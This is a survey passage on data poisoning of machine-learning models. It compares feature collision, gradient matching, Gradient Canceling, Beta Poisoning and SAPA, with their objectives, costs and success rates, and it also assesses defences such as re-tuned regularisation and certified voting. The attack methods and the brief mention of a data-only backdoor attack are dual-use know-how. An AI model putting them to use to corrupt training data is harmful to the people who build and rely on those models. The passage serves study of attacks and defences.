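Several attacks avoid hypergradients. They replace the bilevel problem with a single-level one, so the attacker trains a surrogate at most once and then optimises the poison against fixed parameters. If these attacks do as much damage as bilevel ones, a faster bilevel solver is less useful to an attacker.

### Matching the target's features

*Feature collision*, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2018 in an attack called Poison Frogs, relies on the network's feature extractor $\varphi$, which supplies the last layer with numerical features. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled image $b$, such as a dog, and alters it until its features resemble those of the target $x^t$, such as a bird:

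$$\min_x \; \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x^t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

The first term brings the features together. The second keeps the poison looking like the original dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

This works well if the victim freezes the extractor and trains only the last layer. The poison has the label "dog" and almost the same features as the target, so a last layer that fits the poison will also classify the target as a dog.

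When the victim trains the whole network, the features change. Suppose an image has two pixels and the extractor computes $x_1+10x_2$. The target is $(-1,0)$ and the dog is $(1,0)$, so their features are $-1$ and $1$. Changing the dog's second pixel to $-0.2$ gives it the target's feature of $-1$. This small change is enough because the extractor is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first. If training changes the extractor to $x_1+x_2$, the poison's feature becomes $0.8$, close to that of a clean dog. Training on the poison pushes the extractor in this direction, since a smaller weight on the second pixel makes the poison easier to classify as a dog.

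Cinà writes in his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, that two research groups independently suspected that changing features make these attacks unstable. Both computed their poisons against several networks at once to reduce the problem.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) compared feature collision with other objectives against victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the data, used ten random combinations of target and classes, and trained eight victims for each. The table gives the share of victims that assigned the attacker's label to the target. Bullseye is a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. The limits are the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

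| Attack | Six-layer network, limit 32 | ResNet-18, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

Feature collision can therefore work on a shallow network trained from scratch, although the looser pixel limit may also have helped. The attack almost always failed on ResNet-18.

The comparison with MetaPoison is less reliable. MetaPoison's developers had tuned it for a pixel limit of 8 combined with a colour shift, and Geiping and colleagues say its settings may explain its weak results. For the six-layer network, they ran it with a limit of 16 because it did worse with 32.

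### Matching the target's gradient

The most direct way to make a model misclassify the target would be to add the target to the training data with the wrong label. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can make correctly labelled images push the model's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled target would. Geiping and colleagues proposed this attack, called *gradient matching*.

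Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients on the poisons with their own labels. Both are gradients with respect to the model's parameters. The attacker changes the poisons to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they are opposed. For a model with two parameters, gradients of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ have a cosine of 0.8. A training step of size 0.1 on the poisons would lower the attacker's loss by about $0.1\times(1\times2+2\times1)=0.4$. The objective does not depend on the lengths of the gradients because they vary so much during training that no poison could match them throughout.

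The attack needs only one trained surrogate, whose parameters stay fixed. The attacker updates the poisons 250 times from each of eight random starting points and keeps the set with the best alignment. Each update uses only the poisons, so it takes little computation when there are few of them, and the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training data.

Gradient matching is closely related to the bilevel problem. If the victim took one training step of size $\alpha$ on the poisons alone, the attacker's loss would change by about $-\alpha\langle g_t,g_p\rangle$. Improving the alignment is therefore much like unrolling one training step and ignoring the clean data. One unrolled step was clearly too few in MetaPoison's experiments, so lookahead does not easily explain why gradient matching works. Geiping and colleagues also cite a suggestion that earlier poisoning attacks may have aligned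 gradients as a side effect.

They proved a condition under which ordinary training on poisoned data also serves the attacker. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss and $\gamma$ its angle to $g_t$. If $L$ limits how sharply the gradient of the attacker's loss can change, a training step lowers that loss whenever

$$\alpha L < \frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g\|}\cos\gamma.$$

If the condition holds with some margin throughout training, and the cosine eventually stays above a fixed positive value, $g_t$ shrinks towards zero. The victim then reaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer help the attacker, as in a local solution of the bilevel problem.

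The attack does not guarantee this, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, while the victim passes through many others during training. The theorem also concerns the gradient of all the training data, and the poisons are usually less than 1% of that data. In a test on ResNet-18, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it started positive and then turned negative.

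The poisons also have to work against victims that use *data augmentation*, the random shifts, crops and flips commonly applied to training images. Gradient matching succeeded every time against victims that did not augment their data, but only 32.5% of the time against those that did. When the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poisons, success rose to 91.25%. The attacker achieved this large gain by modeling the victim's training procedure more accurately, without computing a hypergradient.

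### How much computation does gradient matching save?

Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison needs as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. They count three training steps (two unrolled and one on clean data) for each of 24 surrogates in each of 60 updates. They treat each step as an epoch because it involves clean as well as poisoned data, and they double the total to allow for differentiation, which gives $3\times2\times60\times24=8{,}640$. They add 253 epochs for the surrogates' initial training, although the sum they write for this comes to 276.

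Huang and colleagues' own figure of 5,760 passes per poison excludes the clean step and the initial training. It also counts passes rather than epochs. For 500 poisons, it comes to 2.9 million passes, or only 58 epochs on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, but this total excludes the clean images that go through the network with the poisons.

The running times reported for MetaPoison suggest a total in between. Loading already-trained surrogates saved about one of the six GPU-hours. If that hour covered 276 epochs, the other five hours correspond to roughly 1,400 epochs.

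Geiping and colleagues used their own count to estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days on ImageNet, but the lower total would reduce this to about 90. Gradient matching would still be hundreds of times as fast, because it took less than four GPU-hours. It also worked with publicly available ImageNet models, so the attacker didn't have to train one.

The attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in 80% of cases when it poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet and changed each pixel value by at most 8. Geiping and colleagues describe this as the first successful targeted poisoning of modern networks trained from scratch on the full dataset. But they tested only ten cases, with one victim model each, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%.

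These victims had the same architecture as the surrogate. The attack was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, even with a pixel limit of 32. Only one of five models trained on the same poisoned dataset gave the target the attacker's label, although all five had that label among their top five predictions.

On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with 1% poison and a pixel limit of 8, poisons computed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 and 8% of the time against VGG11. Computing the poisons on six surrogates of three architectures, including VGG11, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

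### Choosing the damaged model first

Gradient matching was designed for single targets. For indiscriminate attacks, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first choose bad parameters for the victim's model and then look for data that would make training end at those parameters.

Their reason was that small changes to a model can do far more damage than their earlier attack, TGDA, did. On a convolutional MNIST network, TGDA's poison changed the parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. Changing the parameters directly by 50%, in a direction chosen to increase the loss, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points.

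Their attack, *Gradient Canceling*, uses parameters like these as its goal $w$. Training can stop at $w$ only if the gradient of the training loss is zero there, so the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data:

$$\min_{\text{poison}}\;\tfrac12\,\big\|\,g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w)\,\big\|^2.$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are average gradients, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. In the ridge example, the training gradient is $7\theta-(5+y)$. To move the slope to 0, the attacker sets both $\theta$ and the gradient to zero, which gives a label of $y=-5$. The attacker doesn't have to train a model while optimising the poison.

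The table compares the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when $\varepsilon$ is 3%. Clipping limits the poisons to the range of pixel values in the clean data. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images.

| Victim and data | Gradient Canceling | Gradient Canceling, clipped | Gradient matching | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 22.97 | 11.28 | 3.33 | 2.79 |
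| Three-layer network, MNIST | 6.10 | 3.25 | 2.82 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.55 | 5.87 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.73 | – | 6.01 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 13.22 | – | 5.53 | 4.42 |

Both shortcuts did more damage than TGDA, which is designed to solve the bilevel problem. A true solution would do at least as much damage on the attacker's surrogate as any other poison within the same limits. TGDA therefore seems to have stopped far from the best attack, and Lu and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are under-optimised.

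But Gradient Canceling's advantage comes much more from the parameters it targets than from how it computes the poison. In another experiment, it targeted parameters that TGDA had produced using as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With 3% poison, Gradient Canceling then lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.98 points, slightly less than TGDA did. The results for logistic regression and the three-layer network were also close to TGDA's.

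### How much poison does a chosen model require?

Lu and colleagues also worked out when poison cannot produce the chosen parameters. Their argument is simplest for logistic regression with two classes. Let $t$ be the score that the chosen model gives a poison, with a positive sign if the label is correct. To counter clean data that would shrink the parameters, the poison has to push them outwards, and the strength of its push along $w$ is

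$$\frac{t}{1+e^t}.$$

Moving the poison further out increases $t$ in the numerator. However, the model also becomes more confident that the poison's label is right, so the poison's error shrinks. The two effects balance at $t\approx1.28$, where the push reaches its maximum of about 0.28. No poison can push harder, whatever its features. The poison can therefore hold the parameters in place only if

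$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w,\,g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28},\;0\right\}.$$

Linear regression has no such threshold, because its error grows without limit. In the ridge example, a single poisoned point can produce any slope if its label can take any value.

The threshold depends on the model's confidence as well as its mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the best logistic regression for three training points gives every input a $2/3$ probability of being positive. Raising this to $4/5$ takes two poisoned points, or 67% of the size of the clean data. There is no minimum budget for lowering it to 59%. All three models classify every input as positive, so they have the same accuracy.

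An attacker can use this by choosing a less confident model with the same errors. When Lu and colleagues halved the chosen parameters for logistic regression on MNIST, the damage from 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points. The chosen model's accuracy and the method for computing the poison stayed the same.

For neural networks, $\varepsilon$ must exceed the threshold, but that may not be enough. Also, even if the gradient is zero at the chosen parameters, training may never reach them. With more than two classes, the proven threshold is lower than the value from the two-class formula. For ten classes, it is about a quarter of that value. The paper still reports the two-class value because it predicted the experimental results better.

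An attack can do damage even with a budget below the threshold. For logistic regression on MNIST, the threshold was 1.15 by the two-class formula, or about 0.29 after dividing by four. A budget of 0.03, far below both values, still lowered accuracy by 22.97 points. The poison could not move the model all the way to the chosen parameters, but it moved the model far enough to cause many errors.

These calculations allow the poison to have any features. If the data must stay within limits, some models are unreachable when the attacker's budget is too small, as the ridge example shows. If the single poison's label must lie between $-2$ and 4, the slope can only be between $3/7$ and $9/7$, so the attacker cannot make it 0. Images have a similar limit because their pixel values must stay within a valid range. A pixel's contribution to the gradient of the first layer grows with its value, so a few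 images with impossibly large values can affect that gradient as much as many valid ones.

This is why clipping weakened the attack, cutting the damage in the MNIST tests by 39% to 51%. More poison did not make up for it. With clipping, logistic regression lost 26.77 points of accuracy at a budget of 10% and 28.99 points at 100%, compared with 63.83 and 67.01 points without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues blamed the same restriction for Gradient Canceling's weak results in their comparison.

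### Poisoning linear classifiers without training them

For linear classifiers, an even simpler shortcut may be enough. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) introduced *Beta Poisoning*, in which the attacker puts mislabelled examples where the examples of another class are most common. For instance, an image that looks like a typical 4 gets the label 0, so no straight boundary can separate the classes without errors.

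The attacker measures how typical an image $x$ is by comparing it with each of the $n$ images $x_i$ of that class in a separate dataset:

$$P(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{h}\right).$$

Each term is close to 1 when the images are similar and close to 0 when they are very different, and $h$ sets how quickly it falls as they move apart. To make the search easier, the attacker builds each poison as a weighted mixture of a few real images and optimises only the weights. Fifteen weights were enough for MNIST, instead of 784 pixel values, and 30 for CIFAR-10, instead of 3,072. The attack uses neither the victim's model nor its training data.

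Cinà and colleagues compared it with bilevel attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression. The victims had to separate two classes after training on 400 clean MNIST or 300 clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average time in seconds to compute enough poisons to make up 20% of the final training set. In each cell, the first figure is for stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large parameters) and the second is for weaker.

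| Victim and classes | Bilevel attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 4 and 0 | 123 / 149 | 11.1 / 11.4 |
| Support vector machine, 9 and 8 | 132 / 168 | 11.1 / 11.3 |
| Logistic regression, 4 and 0 | 261 / 460 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| Logistic regression, 9 and 8 | 285 / 458 | 11.2 / 11.5 |
| Support vector machine, frog and ship | 116 / 40 | 7.0 / 6.8 |
| Support vector machine, horse and ship | 79 / 47 | 6.4 / 6.5 |
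| Logistic regression, frog and ship | 16,851 / 6,386 | 8.9 / 8.8 |
| Logistic regression, horse and ship | 17,789 / 7,030 | 6.7 / 6.6 |

Beta Poisoning was between 6 and about 2,600 times as fast as the bilevel attacks. The paper gives accuracy only in graphs, but describes the damage as comparable, and sometimes greater when the victim used weaker regularisation.

The result is surprising because the two methods put poison in different places. In a two-dimensional illustration, the bilevel objective was highest far from most of the data, while Beta Poisoning placed poison toward the middle of a class. When the attacker controls a fifth of the training set, many moderately harmful poisons may be enough. The experiment is weaker evidence about an attacker who can add only a few examples and needs each one to do as much damage as possible.

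### Was computation the constraint?

For linear classifiers, inaccurate hypergradients probably don't explain why a simple heuristic matched the bilevel attacks. Training these classifiers is a convex problem, so the attacks could compute hypergradients accurately. Moreira Costa and colleagues' limits for logistic regression on spam data with 5% poison also support this, since a faster solver would save time but could barely raise the loss.

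A faster solver also helps little when the feature extractor is frozen, since the attacker can predict the effect of training from the features. In his thesis, Cinà similarly concludes that shortcuts make poisoning practical for fine-tuning and linear classifiers, but that it remains impractical in harder settings. He still repeats the survey's expectation about fast bilevel solvers.

The evidence is mixed for targeted attacks on deep networks trained from scratch. Feature collision fails on ResNet-18, which suggests that an attacker has to account for how training changes the network. MetaPoison does this, but needs too much computation for ImageNet. Gradient matching avoids most of that computation and still works. Whether its success counts against the bilevel approach depends partly on whether gradient matching is itself called bilevel. Cinà calls it a heuristic in one chapter and a bilevel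 reformulation in another, and both descriptions are reasonable because the method approximates a single training step.

Targeted attacks could still get stronger, since gradient matching succeeded only 45% of the time on ResNet-18 in the benchmark with a pixel limit of 8. But we cannot tell from the comparison with MetaPoison how much an accurate bilevel solution would add, because MetaPoison also approximates the gradient and may have been poorly tuned.

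Indiscriminate attacks on deep networks best support the view that computation was the constraint. TGDA needed days of computation for ResNet-18 and still did less damage than Gradient Canceling. When the poisons had to be valid images, exact hypergradients did far better than Gradient Canceling, but they required many complete training runs. Some of the attacks' weakness may still come from a poor choice of parameters to aim for. Without a better solver, halving the chosen parameters nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression and increased it by less on both MNIST networks.

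## Does a more accurate solution always give a stronger attack?

A more accurate solution makes a poison stronger against the model, images and training settings the attacker assumed. If the victim's are different, the extra accuracy can fail to help or even weaken the attack. Some training methods also limit the damage a poison can do, however good the solver is.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

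A poison can overfit to the attacker's surrogate, just as a model can overfit by learning accidental details of its training data that don't recur in new data. When Huang and colleagues computed MetaPoison's poisons on a single surrogate, the poisons fitted that network's parameters at one stage of training and failed to steer networks with other random starts. They concluded that it is more important for poisons to generalise to new networks than to be a perfect solution for one network.

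Suppose, for example, that changing the poison in one direction raises the attacker's objective by 1 per unit on every network, because it exploits something that all of them learn. Each network also has its own direction that raises the objective by 3 per unit, but only on that network. All these directions are at right angles to each other, and the total change to the poison can have a length of at most 1.

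If an attacker follows the exact hypergradient for a single surrogate, most of the change to the poisoned data is in a direction specific to that surrogate. Averaging the hypergradient over more surrogates reduces the influence of these individual directions.

| Surrogates | Average gain on the surrogates | Gain on a new victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
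| 100 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The attack computed on a single surrogate works worst on the victim, even though it looks best to the attacker. A more accurate solver can't fix this, because the hypergradient in the example is already exact. Averaging over surrogates does fix it, but MetaPoison's 24 surrogates take 24 times as much computation as one. The returns also diminish. In the example, going from 24 to 100 surrogates takes about four times as much computation and increases the gain on the victim by about 12%.

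Huang and colleagues also argued that an exact hypergradient for one random start and one order of the data overfits to that run, while a short unrolling acts as a *regulariser*, meaning that it limits overfitting. The intuition is that a long unrolling follows the poison's effect through thousands of steps specific to one run. They added that rounding errors build up with every step, so the later steps may distort the gradient.

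They based the claim about overfitting on intuition and on a 2018 study of bilevel solvers for hyperparameter optimisation and meta-learning. They did not compute exact hypergradients for poisoning, and their own comparison gives the claim little support, since twelve unrolled steps worked slightly better than two. Engstrom and colleagues later did very well with exact hypergradients and a new random start for every update. The overfitting therefore seems to come from optimising against the same run repeatedly, and an attacker can avoid it without making the hypergradient less accurate.

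Even when poisons generalise, whether they work on a given victim depends a lot on chance. Huang and colleagues computed six sets of 500 poisons against the same photograph of a bird and trained 300 victims on each set. The six sets worked about equally well, but only about half of the victims mislabelled the bird.

In another of their experiments, the attack was stronger when they optimised for more poisons than the attacker could use. They optimised 5,000 poisons together and used a random 500 of them, which worked better than 500 poisons optimised as a set. They suggest that having more poisons to adjust may help the optimiser find good solutions.

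### Preparing for a worse victim

Averaging over surrogates prepares the attacker for a typical victim. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, instead tried to prepare for a bad one. Their method, SAPA, starts from the fact that many different parameters can fit the same poisoned data. Let $Q(\theta)$ be the attacker's loss on the target, which is low when the model makes the mistake that the attacker wants. Ideally, the attacker would solve

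$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\theta}\;Q(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\theta)\le\tau.$$

The maximum picks out the model that suits the attacker least among all those whose training loss is at most $\tau$. If the poison works on this model, it works on the others too. But searching through all these models is too hard, so SAPA trains one surrogate to the parameters $\theta^\star$ and considers only small changes $v$ to them:

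$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;Q(\theta^\star+v).$$

Suppose one poison gives an attacker's loss of 0.1 at the surrogate's parameters, but the loss rises by 20 per unit the parameters move. Another poison gives a loss of 0.3, which rises by only 2 per unit. The first poison is better under the ordinary objective. With $\rho=0.05$, the value He and colleagues used, the worst losses within that distance are 1.1 and 0.4, so SAPA selects the second.

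The change $v$ takes little computation to find. SAPA computes the gradient of $Q$ at the surrogate's parameters and moves those parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. For targeted attacks, He and colleagues combined this with gradient matching. The attacker aligns the poisons' gradient with the target's gradient at the shifted parameters, and everything else stays the same.

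They then trained ResNet-18 victim models from new random initializations, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and pixel limit | MetaPoison | Gradient matching | Gradient matching with SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 16 | 42.5 | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8 | 28.1 | 35.4 | 48.4 |
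| CIFAR-10, limit 4 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, limit 16 | 50.3 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100, limit 8 | 43.2 | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100, limit 4 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 31.6 |

SAPA improved the attack in every case, by up to 25 points, without a more accurate hypergradient. MetaPoison, which does the most to simulate the victim's training, was the weakest of the three. He et al. blame its unrolling, which they say works properly only if training has a single solution. MetaPoison's settings may also have been poor, as in the earlier comparison by Geiping et al., which gave the same 42.5% for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16.

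SAPA also improved Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack by Souri and colleagues that works through the data alone. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, SAPA raised the attack's success rate from 31.5% to 49.3%.

The gains were smaller when the victim used another architecture. With 1% poison and a limit of 16, SAPA raised the success of gradient matching from 68.5% to 75.2% on MobileNetV2, from 42.9% to 47.6% on VGG11, and from 36.2% to 41.5% on a pretrained vision transformer. With or without SAPA, the attack was only about 59% as successful on VGG11 as on ResNet-18, so SAPA made the poisons stronger in general without making them transfer better to VGG11.

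This fits how the method works. It tests small changes to one network's parameters, but networks with different random starts usually end up much further apart, and networks with different architectures don't even have the same parameters. He and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation does not explicitly consider other architectures. They also tried averaging over up to eight architectures or eight random starts, which gave similar success rates but greatly increased the running time.

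*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the same idea to recommender systems, where attackers inject fake user data. To test the method, the paper varies the surrogate's parameters along two random directions and computes the attacker's loss at 400 grid points. The loss varies much more smoothly than for the same attack without the sharpness term. This confirms that the poison tolerates changes to the surrogate, but the parameters of a separately trained victim model may lie outside the grid.

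### A victim who adjusts the training settings

Most bilevel attacks assume that the victim's training settings stay the same whatever the attacker does. One of these settings is the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large parameters. But people often choose it by training with several values and keeping the one that works best on validation data. If the poison makes the model worse, they may choose a different value.

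The ridge example shows how much this can matter. With a penalty of weight $w$ instead of 1, the trained slope is

$$\theta^\star=\frac{5+y}{6+w}.$$

The attacker who climbed to the label $y=4$ expected a slope of $9/7$. But a victim who tunes the penalty on the clean point $(1,1)$ will choose $w=3$, which returns the slope to exactly 1, so the attack does no damage. Against the label $y=-2$, the victim's best choice is to remove the penalty, which gives a slope of 0.5 and lowers the validation loss only from 0.16 to 0.125. Tuning the penalty can therefore undo a poison that makes the parameters too large, but only partly correct for one that makes them too small.

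Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, built this adjustment into the attacker's problem. The outer problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{\delta}\;L(\mathcal{V},\theta^\star),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation and the victim trains with the penalty $\tfrac12e^{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2$. The victim tunes $\lambda$ on a small set of trusted validation examples. The attacker knows these examples and everything else about the victim, so this is meant as a worst case. The algorithm updates the poison and $\lambda$ together, using hypergradients for both. For neural networks, it also starts from new random parameters after each update, to help the poisons generalise.

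One experiment measured how regularisation affects poisoning in a network with about 266,000 parameters that had to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 512 images, and the attacker controlled up to 85 poisoned images. With weak, fixed regularisation, the test error rose to 12% when the attacker used all 85. When the victim re-tuned the regularisation, the error rose only moderately and levelled off once poison made up about 10% of the data. The tuned regularisation became stronger as the amount of poison grew, especially in the later layers of the network. Strong, fixed regularisation also kept the error stable, but made the model less accurate when there was no attack.

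*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) repeated the experiment with 5,000 training images, up to 35% poison and two kinds of penalty, with similar results. Re-tuning protected the neural networks more than logistic regression. The attacks did little damage to victims who re-tuned, and short unrolling cannot be the reason, because the paper differentiated through as many training steps as the victims took (up to 800).

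An attacker who assumes a fixed penalty can therefore compute an excellent poison and still badly overestimate its effect. But the strongest attack may do more damage than these experiments suggest, because alternating between the poison and the penalty is not guaranteed to find it. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* also acknowledges that its tuned penalties may not be the best ones. Re-tuning the penalty requires validation data that the attacker has not touched. Both papers studied only indiscriminate attacks, where poison visibly lowers accuracy on the validation data. A targeted attack may leave this accuracy unchanged, so the victim would have no reason to re-tune.

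Some training methods weaken poison even if the victim does not react to it. *Mix-Up* trains a model on blends of pairs of images. In He and colleagues' tests, it cut the success of gradient matching with SAPA from 80.1% to 65.5%. *Adversarial training* trains a model on images altered to raise its loss, so that it learns to resist small changes. When the attacker slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image, ordinary training with the strongest version of the attack gave 9.6% accuracy, no better than guessing, while adversarial training gave 72.5%. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from about 95% to 85%.

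Gradient matching was more successful when the victim model was trained with Adam or with random patches of each image covered up.

### How tests overstate success

When experimenters test a targeted attack on the same image they optimised it against, a better solver appears to make the attack stronger, even if the poison would not work on another photograph.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested this by flipping the target image left to right. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of cases in a reproduction of the original experiment, but in only 7% with the flipped image. An attacker can reduce this problem by including several views of the target in the outer objective. Huang and colleagues did this with more than ten altered versions of the same image, and MetaPoison could still reach double-digit success rates.

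Indiscriminate attacks can overfit to the attacker's validation data. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, logistic regression without regularisation lost more accuracy on two of three datasets when the attacker had a larger validation set. With a small set, the poisons fitted the validation images too closely.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the original experiments differed too much to compare. Some used only one pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, and some ran as few as ten trials. The original tests of feature collision and a related attack, convex polytope, used models trained with the Adam optimiser and without data augmentation. Switching to the more common stochastic gradient descent with augmentation cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and of convex polytope from 88% to 19%.

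They then built a benchmark that limited pixel changes to 8, chose targets and classes at random, and used 100 trials for most tests. On models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned data, gradient matching averaged a 26% success rate across three architectures. The five other attacks, including feature collision and convex polytope, all stayed below 3%.

The benchmark also shows how much an attack can depend on knowing the victim's model. With a frozen feature extractor on TinyImageNet, Bullseye succeeded in 100% of trials when the attacker knew the extractor and 10.5% when the victim used a different one. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 85% and 8.5%. A better solver could not have raised the TinyImageNet success rate for the known extractor, yet the attack usually failed when the extractor was different.

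When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poison at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates changed without a consistent trend, so even the poisoning budget is a less reliable measure than it seems. None of the attacks in their benchmark unrolls training, so the benchmark does not show whether bilevel attacks are more or less fragile. But its results are a reason to distrust small differences between solvers when the experiments used a single training set-up.

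### A limit that no solver can pass

A better attacker might overcome any of the failures described so far. A *certified defence*, however, gives a guarantee that holds against any attacker who stays within a fixed poisoning budget. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced one whose guarantee follows from counting votes.

The victim splits the training data into $k$ non-overlapping parts and trains a separate model on each. Each model predicts a class for an image, and the victim chooses the class predicted most often. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding a poison does not move any other example to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model.

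Under these conditions, an inserted poison ends up in one part and affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. The leader loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result stays the same after any $r$ insertions as long as

$$n_1-n_2>2r.$$

With a lead of 90 votes, 44 poisons can reduce the lead to 2 at worst, so the prediction does not change. A 45th could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on how the victim breaks ties. Changing an existing example can affect two models, because it counts as removing one example and inserting another. With the same lead, the prediction therefore stays the same under any 22 such changes.

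This argument holds regardless of what the poisons contain or how the attacker found them. The guarantee holds even if a single poison gives the attacker complete control of one model, and an exact solution to the bilevel problem can't give the attacker more control than that.

Levine and Feizi guaranteed that the predictions for at least half of the test images would withstand more than 500 inserted poisons on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10. Nine poisons are less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training data, and the attacks above usually used 500. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, even against a few poisons. Huang and colleagues found that MetaPoison sometimes succeeded with five, and occasionally with one.

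The guarantee is much weaker on CIFAR-10 because each model trains on only a small part of the data. To withstand $r$ insertions however ties are broken, the victim needs at least $2r+1$ models, even if they all agree. For 500 poisons, that means 1,001 models, each trained on about 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. This is about five images per class, far too few to classify photographs accurately. Handwritten digits are much simpler, so the combined vote can still be accurate when each model has trained on only about 60 of them. Adding models therefore extends the guarantee to more poisons but makes each model less accurate.

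If the attacker can change only labels, the victim can partly avoid this drawback. Levine and Feizi trained every model on all the images without their labels, and divided only the labels among the models.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees than earlier work from the same data. It uses each example in several models, in a pattern that limits which votes a poisoned example can affect. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained without poison.

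*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no training method can tolerate more poisons than roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If 500 examples are enough, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate at most around 100 poisons, up to a constant factor. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if it uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples. If the conjecture is true, victims can substantially improve their guarantees only by collecting more data or learning from fewer examples.

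### Can computational hardness protect a victim?

Certified defences hold against attackers with unlimited computing power. Weaker protection would be enough if harmful poisons existed but took too long to find. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe their version of the bilevel problem as strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even when its numbers are small.

The NP-hardness of bilevel optimisation concerns finding the best poison in every possible case, but an attacker only needs one that is good enough for one particular dataset. In Moreira Costa and colleagues' experiments, a local solver quickly found damaging attacks that no run could prove optimal. Hardness would protect the victim only if all sufficiently damaging poisons were hard to find, on typical data as well as in the worst case. NP-hardness does not guarantee this stronger kind of hardness, which researchers believe the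 problems used in cryptography have.

Huang and colleagues mention learning methods that use computational hardness as a research topic. They also noted in 2020 that MetaPoison needed far more computation than attacks that alter a model's inputs after training, which gave defenders time to prepare. This protection disappears as attacks become faster, and gradient matching removed much of it for targeted attacks within months.

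### When better optimisation should help

A better solver can help an attacker most when the surrogate trains as the victim does, including the same architecture, optimiser, data augmentation and any settings that the victim re-tunes. If the attacker doesn't know these details, they may do better by using the computation to train more varied surrogates or to make the attack more tolerant of changes in the parameters.

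Training also has to respond smoothly to changes in the data. The training of Engstrom and colleagues' surrogate model did, and most of the damage from the attack carried over to a standard version of the same network.

Finally, a stronger attack must be possible. If the victim uses voting, the budget must exceed the number of poisons that the winning class's lead can withstand. With ordinary training, current attacks must be much weaker than the best possible attack, and for logistic regression on the spam data they were not. Nobody has computed a comparable upper limit for deep networks, but the large gains from SAPA and from exact hypergradients show that earlier attacks were far from the best possible.

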